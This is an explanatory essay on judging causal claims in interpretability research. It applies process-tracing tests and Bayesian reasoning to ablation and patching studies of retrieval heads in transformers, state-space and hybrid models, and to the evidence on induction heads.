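Observing every step in a sequence does not show that each step caused the next. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang 2026) discusses a study that found that, in the Second Chechen War, foreign fighters arrived, training camps opened, and rebels then used more radical tactics. The philosopher Rosa Runhardt objected that this did not show that the camps led to the tactics, and recommended comparing the war with similar conflicts that foreign fighters had not joined.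 Wang replies that sufficiently similar conflicts are hard to find, which also makes Mill's method of difference hard to use on countries.

Wang's partial solution is to look at the details of the outcome. Different causes can produce the same general outcome, but the details usually differ, given some background assumptions. For example, Vesla Weaver studied why the United States passed harsh crime laws in the late 1960s and argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights were using the issue of crime to regain control. Two rival explanations were rising crime and public anger at the civil rights movement.

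The details of the laws fit Weaver's explanation better. Between 1965 and 1969, lawmakers introduced nearly 100 pieces of federal legislation against rioting, which rising crime does not explain, because property crime was growing fastest. They also changed one bill so that police funding went to state governments instead of cities, a technical change that few angry voters would have cared about.

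In a neural network, ablation largely meets Runhardt's demand, but it may not show what a component does, so the details of the outcome are still useful. Suppose a head finds dictionary entries by their first letter. When the model gets "scallops" wrong, it should then often give the value of another word beginning with S. If only one of the 19 wrong entries begins with S, random mistakes would give its value about 5% of the time.

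But random mistakes may not be the best rival explanation. A head that matches words by their overall spelling might also confuse "scallops" with "scallions". To make this a smoking-gun test, the researcher has to choose words for which the two mechanisms would produce different errors, and predict those errors before seeing the results. Even then, a distinctive pattern may not identify the whole mechanism. The scores of clock and pizza networks differ exactly as expected from their two algorithms, but later work found that much of the networks' internal geometry is the same.

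### Why a false cause can pass a restoration test

If copying one head's activity into a failing run restores the right answer, that seems to be especially good evidence that the head is relevant. However, the copied activity may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, which would weaken the evidence.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can produce activity that the network never produces on its own. Suppose that the activity of two neurons always stays within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). A researcher takes the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1). Both points are within the circle, but the combination, (1, 1), is outside it, 1.41 from the centre.

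This is harmless if the difference does not affect the later layers. It can mislead if the unusual state activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer but that the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. An unnatural intervention can still show that a signal can control the answer, but it is poor evidence that the model normally uses that signal.

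In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts but could become active when an intervention produced unusual activity. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them.

Interventions that researchers optimise for success were especially vulnerable. In distributed alignment search, a program learns which direction in a model's activity to replace so that the answer changes as predicted. Liu and Chen used it on models with three kinds of planted pathway that produce abnormal activity in individual neurons. Between 81% and 100% of the successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when the task was to choose between "he" and "she", compared with 0.2% to 76% when the task was to choose the right verb form.

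Checking whether the altered activity looked normal did not solve the problem, because on the pronoun task, the misleading successes were by two common distance measures closer to natural activity than the genuine ones.

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended on individual neurons being outside their normal range. The exception was a search that could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of that search's successes on verb forms depended on such activity when it excluded only a few directions. The low figure for standard methods is encouraging, but the check can miss cases where only the combination of neurons is abnormal. In models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of misleading successes of this kind, compared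 with 80% to 94% of those where individual neurons behaved abnormally.

A restoration test is strongest when the researcher copies natural activity from another prompt without optimising it, because an optimised search can succeed even when the model does not use the proposed signal. Suppose that such a search succeeds 90% of the time when the model uses the signal and 60% of the time when it does not. Success then raises the probability that the model uses the signal from 0.5 to only 0.6.

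### Disputes about the likelihoods

Social scientists disagree about whether anyone can assign these probabilities honestly. Collier's original version of the tests avoided numbers and sorted evidence by whether passing a test was necessary or sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. In a 2019 addendum, Collier welcomed work by Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs that treats necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) reanalysed an earlier study of taxes on economic elites, using explicit Bayesian reasoning in place of the four tests. They regard the probabilities as rational degrees of belief, given limited information.

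Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, calls this a useful framework for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, but disputes that it prevents confirmation bias. Zaks concludes that in many respects the method as it stands "introduces more bias than it corrects for". Bennett, Charman and Fairfield defend the method in a reply, *Understanding Bayesianism*, and try to clarify how to compare more than two hypotheses and revise them as evidence arrives.

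Zaks's concern is serious when the likelihoods are guesses. Passing the smoking-gun test in the table raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 0.94 if the likelihood of passing when the hypothesis is false is 0.02, but only to 0.75 if that likelihood is 0.1 and to 0.6 if it is 0.2. A historian may have no good way to choose among these three likelihoods.

Interpretability researchers can often measure how frequently false hypotheses pass a test. If they remove 20 random heads from the same layers, one at a time, and 3 of the removals do as much damage as removing the proposed head, then the probability that a false hypothesis passes is roughly 0.15. This estimate covers only one way the hypothesis could be false, which is that the proposed head matters no more than a random one. The head might instead matter because it handles the format of the list, and removing it would then also do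 more damage than removing a random head.

The likelihood under a true hypothesis is harder to measure, because researchers rarely know a model's real mechanism. They can estimate it by planting a known mechanism, as Liu and Chen did, and counting how often the test detects it. If they can't measure either likelihood, it is better to calculate the result for a range of plausible values than to report a single number.

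### Rival hypotheses that can both be true

Bayes' rule compares a hypothesis with its denial, but researchers often compare two explanations that can both be true. In the same addendum, Collier credits Zaks with showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For example, two heads may both look up dictionary entries, so evidence that one does is not automatically evidence that the other doesn't.

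The solution is to list the combinations as separate hypotheses. Suppose head A, head B, both or neither may do the lookup, and each possibility has a prior probability of 0.25. Suppose also that removing the only lookup head causes visible damage 95% of the time, as does removing both heads if at least one does the lookup. Removing one of two lookup heads causes visible damage 30% of the time, because the other usually compensates. Removing heads that have nothing to do with the task causes it 10% of the time.

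| Evidence so far | Only A | Only B | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Removing A does no visible damage | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Removing B does no visible damage either | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Removing both does visible damage | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

A researcher who stopped after two ablations would probably dismiss both heads. The third ablation makes it likely that both do the lookup. A researcher who had considered only two hypotheses, "A does the lookup" and "B does the lookup", would have found this result confusing, because each head had already failed its own test.

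### Evidence that is not independent

Mahoney argues that several straws in the wind can add up to strong support, because a false hypothesis is unlikely to pass many tests by luck. This is true only if the tests can fail separately. Suppose a true hypothesis is twice as likely as a false one to pass each of three tests. If the tests are independent, passing all three multiplies the odds by eight and raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.89. If the second and third tests only repeat the first, the probability should rise only to 0.67.

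On Ahmad and colleagues' account, setting a head's output to zero, to its average and to its value on a random prompt are three doses of the same intervention rather than three separate tests, so they largely share the same weaknesses. If a backup component hides the damage from one, it will probably hide some of the damage from the others. Running the same ablation on more prompts does not help with this problem either.

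Combining tests that depend on different generalisations gives stronger evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a pattern in which ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, patching restores it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects also appear on new examples. Compensation can hide the effect of an ablation but is unlikely to produce a false restoration. Unnatural activity can produce a false restoration but does not explain why a simpler replacement works on new prompts. These tests can still share a flaw. For example, if every prompt has the correct entry at the top of the dictionary, a head that always copies the first value could pass all of them.

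### From two models to a claim about architecture

If a lookup head in a transformer and another in a state-space model both pass a varied set of tests, the researcher has good evidence for two claims, one about each model. If only the transformer's head passes, the state-space model may lack such a head, or it may have one that other components back up better. Researchers have to check the strength of each test separately in each model before they can treat a difference in results as a difference in mechanism.

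Even if tests inside finished models establish that the mechanisms differ, the tests don't show that the architecture caused the difference, because the architecture acts earlier, during training. In Mahoney's notation, where X is the architecture, M the mechanism and Y the behaviour, these tests are evidence about the link from M to Y. Testing the link from X to M requires training both architectures repeatedly.

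Checkpoints can provide a hoop test for part of this process. If a transformer retrieves well because it has developed sharply focused heads, its retrieval should not improve long before those heads appear. Passing would be only weak evidence, because many other parts of the model develop at the same time.

Showing both links does not establish that the architecture changes the behaviour. State-space layers might make lookup heads less focused, which lowers accuracy, but also help the model retrieve information in some other way, and the two effects could cancel out. A claim that the architecture changes behaviour therefore also needs a direct measurement of the total effect across training runs.

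## Worked example: retrieval in transformers and state-space models

Bick and colleagues explain poor retrieval in state-space models with a mediation claim. They argue that state-space layers make a few heads focus less sharply, and that this weaker focus lowers retrieval scores. Their experiments support some parts of this claim much better than others, and later studies have tested several parts on other models.

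### Four models, one of them a copy

The table compares the four models they examined. SWDE tests whether a model can extract facts from the text of web pages.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Zamba-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that mix tokens | Attention | Mamba-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 and attention, 6 to 1 |
| Blocks that process words separately | Yes | Yes, copied from Llama | No | Yes, shared between layers |
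| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 12 billion, imitating Llama | About 5.8 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| MMLU | 68.1% | 60.7% | About 61% | 65.1% |
| SWDE | 90.8% | 20.0% | No score given | 91.7% |

Falcon-Mamba's token count and MMLU score are calculations from related published figures.

Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025, *Llamba*) distilled Llamba from Llama. They replaced Llama's attention with Mamba-2 layers and trained these to reproduce first Llama's attention weights, then the output of each layer, and finally the predictions of the whole model. The two models match in depth, width and vocabulary, so they are a much closer pair than Llama and Falcon-Mamba.

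Llamba was distilled from Llama, so its resemblance to Llama is only weak evidence that different architectures arrive at the same mechanism. Its main retrieval heads for MMLU are in layers 16 and 17, like Llama's, but the layer-by-layer distillation would probably have put them there even if the two architectures don't converge on their own. Falcon-Mamba was trained without Llama as a teacher, so it provides better evidence of convergence, but it differs from Llama in many other ways.

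Most of the experiments use MMLU, an imperfect measure of the retrieval gap. Llamba trails Llama by 7 points on MMLU but by 71 on SWDE. MMLU scores also depend heavily on training. Falcon3-Mamba, which has no attention layers, is a successor to Falcon-Mamba trained on 1.5 trillion more tokens and better data. It scores 65.0% on MMLU, compared with 64.7% for Zamba-2 and 68.0% for Llama in the same tests.

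### Gather and aggregate

Suppose a model reads the question "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?" followed by four options on separate lines: A. Iron, B. Mercury, C. Zinc, D. Copper. The prompt ends with "Answer:". Bick and colleagues describe the retrieval of the letter as follows:

1. Earlier layers supply the knowledge that mercury fits the question.
2. At the line break after each option, a **gather head** collects the letter and text of that option. Each line break now carries a summary of one option.
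3. At the end of the prompt, an **aggregate head** looks back at the four line breaks, gives most of its weight to the one after "Mercury", and copies its summary.
4. The summary includes the letter, so the model answers B.

In Llama, head L16H22 gathers and head L17H24 aggregates. The same two steps can look up a dictionary entry. The line break after "scallops: 84" then holds both the word and its value.

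An aggregate head in Llama puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens. In Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, some of the weight falls on neighbouring tokens, which mixes irrelevant content into the answer. Bick and colleagues attribute this spread to the fixed-size state, which makes abrupt shifts of focus difficult.

### Two heads in a pruned model, twenty in the full one

Bick and colleagues removed Llama's layers one at a time, starting from the end. Scores on tests of factual and common-sense knowledge fell steadily, but the MMLU score barely changed until they removed layer 17, when it collapsed. Their pruned Llama therefore ends at layer 17. Removing L17H24 from this pruned model lowered its MMLU score to about the level of guessing, just as removing L16H22 had, and the average on the knowledge tests again stayed at 39%.

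The main rival explanation is that removing a head damages the model generally. This should lower the knowledge scores too, and they stayed stable, but the comparison is too insensitive to rule it out. Guessing would score about 33% on those tests, so the pruned model had only 6 points to lose.

The full model provides a better test. Removing the 20 heads that matter most for dictionary lookups lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, but its knowledge average fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. Bick and colleagues also tested the same science questions in two formats. Removing the 20 heads lowered the score by 35 points when the model had to write its answer in a conversation, and by 8 points when the test only compared the probabilities of the possible answers. General damage would rarely be this selective, so these results are close to conclusive evidence that the 20 heads serve retrieval.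 A comparison with 20 random heads from the same layers would make the case stronger.

But the 20 heads do not include L16H22 or L17H24, and neither is among the top 50 in the ranking that Bick and colleagues used. In another dictionary experiment, though, removing L17H24 lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 62%. They note that adding a space at the end of the prompt spreads the task over more heads, so the ranking depends on small details of the test. Removing the top ten heads from the full model lowers its MMLU score by only 6 points. Retrieval in the complete Llama therefore relies on closer to 2% of its heads than on one or two heads.

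### Weaker evidence in the state-space models

Bick and colleagues repeated the pruning with the two state-space models. The table gives MMLU scores in percent.

| Pruned model | Both kinds of head | No gather heads | No aggregate heads | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

If gathering and aggregating are two steps of one process, removing either kind of head should do as much damage as removing both. Llama passes this hoop test, but Falcon-Mamba fails it. Falcon-Mamba's separate losses of 16.4 and 12.9 points add up to 29.3, close to the 27.3 it loses when both kinds of head are removed. Two groups of heads that contributed independently would produce this pattern. Some information may reach the aggregate heads by another route, but a strict two-step process does not fit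 Falcon-Mamba. Llamba's results fall between those of the other two models.

Another experiment restricted what the remaining heads could attend to. Gather heads could attend only to tokens within each option, and aggregate heads only to the summaries. Bick and colleagues report that all three models remained as accurate as their unmodified versions. This is a fairly demanding hoop test, because accuracy would have dropped if the heads had relied on other connections.

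The same result is hard to reconcile with the mediation claim. The restriction blocks the leakage onto neighbouring tokens that is supposed to hurt state-space models, so it should have raised their scores. But the restriction may not be a fair test of sharpness, because it does not change how a head divides its weight among the four summaries. It is also unclear whether "unmodified" refers to the full models or the pruned ones, and pruning alone had lowered Falcon-Mamba's score by about 14%.

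The evidence for the diffuse focus comes from looking at attention patterns, not from a numerical measure of sharpness. Bick and colleagues add two indirect signs. One is that the pruned Llama needs one aggregate head to reach 98% of its full MMLU score, while Llamba needs two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needs four to reach 86%. But Falcon-Mamba's need for more heads is weak evidence about focus, because each of its heads is a single channel, one of 8,192 in a layer, whereas a Llama head carries 128 numbers.

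The other sign is that removing 30 heads lowered MMLU by 29 points in Llama but by less than 3 in Llamba. Bick and colleagues infer that Llamba spreads retrieval over many weak heads, but their ranking may instead have missed the important ones. When they removed Llamba's heads one at a time, dictionary accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.1% for every head ranked from 10th to 50th. With 1,000 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so much of the order could be noise. This sign, like the first, is only weak evidence.

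### Putting attention back

Zamba-2 offers a different kind of evidence because it has both attention and state-space layers. Bick and colleagues disabled nine of its attention heads at the last token only, which blocks aggregation but leaves other functions intact. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. This result had to occur if the hybrid leaves aggregation to attention, so that claim passes a hoop test. But the experiment did not alter the state-space heads, and the result would look much the same if both kinds of head performed aggregation together.

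The most direct evidence comes from the state-space imitation of Llama whose layers each learned separately. Restoring Llama's layer 17 raised its MMLU score from 33% to 50%. Restoring only one head from that layer, L17H24, gave 44%, and adding a second, L17H27, accounted for the rest of the gain. The replacement is a smoking-gun test against three rival explanations. Extra training can't explain the gain, because the model wasn't trained after the swap. Extra parameters or a general benefit from attention can't explain it either, because most of the other layers brought no improvement when Bick and colleagues restored them in the same way.

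The experiment is much weaker evidence against the possibility that the imitation was unfinished. The distilled Llamba has the same design and no attention layers, but its layers also trained together, and Bick, Katsch and colleagues report that it scores 61%. Training without any attention therefore closed 28 of the 35 points between the imitation and Llama. The experiment shows that layer 17 was unusually hard to copy in isolation, but this is only weak evidence that state-space layers cannot perform its function.

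*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, avoids this problem by training every version fully. The team ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by their importance for dictionary lookups, kept the top few, replaced the rest with state-space heads, and trained the result to imitate the original. They did the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two columns of the table show what share of the gap between keeping no attention heads and keeping all of them was closed by keeping ten.

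| Test | No attention heads | Ten | All 512 | Gap closed, Llama | Gap closed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.4% | Over 99% | 100% |
| SWDE | 27.7% | 71.1% | 75.3% | 91% | 99% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.1% | 34.4% | 35.8% | 87% | 87% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 50.7% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 66% | 54% |
| MMLU | 39.2% | 42.1% | 45.0% | 50% | 44% |

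The dictionary result is partly circular because the same task was used to select the heads, but SWDE is a separate test. Which heads were kept also mattered more than how many. Keeping all 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 preserved 82% of the original model's average on these five tests, while keeping only the ten selected heads preserved 95%. Arbitrary extra attention would therefore probably not have done as well, although ten random heads would be a closer control.

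According to the best figures available, a few heads explain nearly all of the retrieval gap on tasks that mostly require looking things up, and about half of it on MMLU. But keeping an attention head preserves its sharp focus, its access to every earlier token and everything it learned in training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharpness.

### The conflict with small models

Arora and colleagues seemed to find that transformers and most state-space models retrieve by different mechanisms. In their main task, the input was a list such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" followed by "C", and the correct answer was 3. They corrupted the first C, which made the models fail, and then restored the original activity at one position just before the second layer. If restoring it at the 3 brings back the correct answer, the first layer must already have added information about the C at the 3's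 position.

In the largest transformer, this raised the probability of the right answer from 5% to 100%. It had no effect in the largest Mamba model, but restoring the activity at the final C raised the probability from 5% to 90%. Mamba's first layer had already retrieved the answer by that point.

Further analysis reduced the contrast. Each Mamba layer begins with a short convolution, which blends every token with the few before it. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, the convolution moved information about the C to the token after the 3, and the state-space part of the same layer then looked it up. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba also uses two steps. The convolution collects a pair's information on the token that follows it, much as a gather head does at a line break.

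Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict to the small size of these models and their artificial tasks. A second task in the same study, which uses pairs whose items need not be next to each other, partly supports them. Mamba models without convolutions learned nothing on the first task, but they learned the second with a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's. The task can therefore change the mechanism even when the models stay small. The effect of size is harder to judge. Arora and colleagues varied the width of their models sixteenfold on the first task, and the mechanisms of the transformers and Mamba models mostly stayed the same. But all of these models had at most three layers, so neither study shows whether much deeper models would solve the same task differently.

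The remaining disagreement is mostly about which part of the layer does the gathering. Bick and colleagues disabled whole heads, which removes the contributions of the convolution and the state together. Arora and colleagues' restoration test could separate the two if someone ran it on Falcon-Mamba with dictionary prompts.

The distinction matters for deciding which part of the architecture causes the difficulty. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to match a sequence of three numbers with its reverse, which was easy for transformers and hard for Mamba. Mamba improved greatly when they let its state-space part read the input directly, bypassing the convolution, and added positional encoding. They attribute the difficulty to the convolution rather than the state. Reversing a sequence is not the same as retrieving from a long text, and they made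 both changes at once. Still, a weakness attributed to "state-space layers" may come from a part other than the fixed-size state.

### Hybrid models in 2026

Studies of hybrids have since examined the division of labour that Bick and colleagues saw in Zamba-2. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B on a text, then erased either the attention layers' record of it or the recurrent layers' state before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items when only the attention record remained, but scored zero when only the recurrent state did. The pattern reversed for instructions about which language to answer in.

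Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one memory puts a model in an unnatural state, so they also combined the attention record of one text with the recurrent state of another. In at least 99% of cases, the models answered with the value from the first text in the language requested in the second. This is a smoking-gun test for these two models because both memories came from real prompts and few rival explanations predict such a clean split. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) likewise found that, in Qwen3.5, attention contributes more to answering retrieval questions and recurrent layers contribute more to predicting ordinary text.

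*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studies questions that need two lookups. For example, a model reads that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and is then asked where the ball is. It must first find Alice, then use her name as a key to find the garden. By moving internal activity between stories, Kale and colleagues found that an attention layer used the key to retrieve the answer in all twelve models they tested, including transformers. In four hybrids they examined more closely, recurrent layers carried the key to that attention layer.

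They also found that retrieval can continue after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, changing a fact in the memory of the later recurrent layers multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Afendulev and colleagues' score of zero does not contradict this, because they counted correct answers, and in normal operation these shifts were too small to change which answer ranked first. The two studies also tested different models.

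Architecture does not explain which hybrids have this extra route. NVIDIA made one model that has it by pruning and distilling a larger model that does not. Kale and colleagues point out that their twelve models differ in training as well as design, so comparing them cannot show what causes the difference.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found a larger role for recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Removing the first recurrent layer reduced dictionary accuracy to 5% or less, even with every attention layer intact. A later group of recurrent layers determines which entry the attention layers look up. When Zeng and colleagues copied this group's output from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, Qwen3.5-9B gave the first word's value in 97% to 99% of cases.

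Removing the same group left accuracy on the main task at 100% because later attention layers still found the answer, so ablation alone would not have revealed the group's role. Zeng and colleagues also inserted the group from a Qwen model into a Granite model, using linear maps to translate between the two. This restored accuracy to 92% in the smaller pair of models and 94% in the larger, while control replacements reached at most 28%. The two families were trained separately, so this is good evidence that they divide the work in a similar way.

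Gather-and-aggregate has no equivalent of this step. It describes how a head finds and copies an entry, but not how the model determines which entry to retrieve.

### Verdicts

The within-model claim is strongest for Llama, where a small share of the heads performs much of the retrieval. In Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, the heads that Bick and colleagues identified clearly matter in the pruned models, but the evidence that they form a two-step process is mixed.

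The claim that attention performs most exact lookups is well supported for hybrids as a class, since it holds in models from several developers and under several kinds of intervention. Recurrent layers help determine what the attention heads retrieve, so retrieval does not depend on a few of those heads alone. These findings are weaker evidence about models without attention. In a hybrid, attention layers may end up performing lookups because they learn them more easily, even if state-space layers could perform them alone.

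The claim that state-space layers make retrieval heads less focused is plausible but unproven. Llamba is partly a copy of Llama, so the evidence is effectively from one transformer and one independently trained state-space model. These two differ in data and in several parts of their design, and nobody knows how much retrieval heads vary in focus between training runs.

The experiments support only part of the mediation claim. A few heads account for most of the gap on simple lookups in the distilled models, and about half of it on MMLU. It is still unclear whether they do so because they focus more sharply, since none of these experiments varied sharpness alone. To test this, a researcher could blur the aggregate heads in the full Llama until they were as diffuse as Falcon-Mamba's, then measure how much the gap in retrieval scores shrank.

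## Changing the suspected cause and training again

Blurring the aggregate heads in a trained Llama model would show how much the model depends on their sharp focus, but not whether attention layers produced that focus. The direct test of a claim about architecture is to train models with and without the suspected feature on the same data and compare the mechanisms they develop.

Even then, the training settings may suit one architecture better than another. The feature may also bring other changes, such as extra parameters, and its effect may differ in models too large to retrain.

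### Letting one-layer models form induction heads

One of the best-known architectural tests in interpretability concerns induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. To predict B after "A B C A", an ordinary transformer needs two heads in different layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next token, so the representation of B records that A came before it. The induction head then attends to B because it followed an A, and raises B's probability. A one-layer transformer can't use this method because all its heads work at the same time.

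Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might perform most in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after a few billion tokens of training, just as induction heads appeared. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the abrupt rise.

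One-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so Olsson and colleagues also made a much smaller change to the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each available token. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces the key $k_j$ of token $j$ with a mixture:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

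Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. The key for B now contains information about the A before it, so a single layer is enough to find the token that followed an earlier A.

With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement in in-context learning. In two-layer models, the improvement came earlier than in matching models without it. Extra capacity is not a plausible explanation, because the change adds only one parameter per head, or 12 in a one-layer model.

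The one-layer smeared-key model improved even though it has no second attention layer. This weakens another explanation, that the abrupt improvement in ordinary models happens when attention layers learn to work together, which could enable many mechanisms besides induction heads.

The test is limited because smeared keys let a head use the previous token for any purpose, not only induction, and because Olsson and colleagues trained only one- and two-layer models, each once. Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between the one-layer models, because an ordinary one-layer model cannot implement the usual two-head mechanism. The earlier improvement in the two-layer model is less certain, but Trott found that previous-token heads form at very consistent times across seeds, which makes chance a less likely explanation there too.

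### The evidence in small and large models

The smeared-key experiment is one of six lines of evidence in the paper. The table gives Olsson and colleagues' ratings of how well each line supports the claim that induction heads perform most in-context learning. The small models in the table have attention layers but no blocks that process each token separately. The large models have up to 13 billion parameters.

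| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also perform more abstract tasks | No rating | Plausibility only |
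| The weights of small models show how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | No rating |
| Large models develop in much the same way as small ones | Not applicable | Analogy only |

The evidence from large models is therefore mostly correlational. Each model also had only about 15 checkpoints, so two changes could seem simultaneous even if one came well before the other.

The examples of abstract tasks come from a 13-billion-parameter model. One of its induction heads matched words across English, French and German sentences. Another processed lines such as "July bird" and "purple snake", each followed by a number for its category, and gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines in the same category. They show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning these heads account for.

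### The challenge from function-vector heads

In-context learning often refers more narrowly to few-shot learning, which is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task and then a new item to complete.

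They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. Some heads scored highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test on each group without removing heads that ranked in the top 2% on the other measure. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it a lot.

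Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads by where they attend, which gave function-vector heads an advantage. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. However, the advantage does not explain why induction heads mattered no more than random heads.

The choice of outcome matters more, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from using one name for two abilities. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, the order reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

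Induction heads may also matter during training even if the finished model barely uses them. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models may need the simpler induction heads to develop the more complex function-vector heads. To test this, a researcher would have to suppress induction heads during training, rather than ablate them in a finished model, and see whether function-vector heads still formed. Yin and Steinhardt leave that experiment to future work.

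Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite, encouraging induction heads by changing the training data. They added snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. At first, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute with and without snippets.

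The snippets reliably increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot learning. At 1 billion parameters, the best snippet model averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text. That model did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item. Removing the strongest induction heads also caused a larger relative drop in the models trained only on natural text than in the snippet models. The extra induction activity therefore seems to have been largely redundant.

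This experiment also changed the amount of natural text, because compute was fixed and the snippets replaced some of it. The harm from losing that text could have cancelled out a benefit from induction heads. The result is good evidence against using these snippets to improve few-shot learning, but weaker evidence that induction heads are unimportant.

The evidence supports the original claim well for small attention-only models and for Olsson and colleagues' measure. Induction heads probably contribute to that measure in larger models too. The evidence does not support the broader claim that they perform most few-shot learning in large models, though they may help form the heads that do.

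### The smaller Olmo runs

Differences in training data made it hard to interpret the comparison between Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B. Merrill and colleagues removed this problem in smaller runs, in which every architecture had the same data, optimizer settings and evaluation. They trained models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 160 tokens per parameter.

They tried 14 architectures, varying the type of recurrent layer, the share and placement of attention layers, and details of Gated DeltaNet. The table gives average scores on mathematics, code and question answering for six architectures at four of the sizes. The scores are in bits per byte, which measure prediction error, so lower is better. The hybrids in the table have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The "tracking extension" is the change to Gated DeltaNet that should help it follow a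 changing situation.

| Architecture | 60M | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Same hybrid without the tracking extension | 1.086 | 0.828 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

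The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the transformer at all seven sizes. If each architecture were equally likely to win at each size, this would happen once in 128 times. The result therefore supports the 7-billion-parameter comparison, which also favored the hybrid but had a difference in data that these comparisons did not.

The size of the advantage is less clear, because it shrank from 0.078 at 60 million parameters to 0.013 at 1 billion. The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer at the six smaller sizes but lost at 1 billion, so the claim that adding recurrent layers improves a transformer is too broad. This exception would not have shown up in a study that stopped at 760 million parameters.

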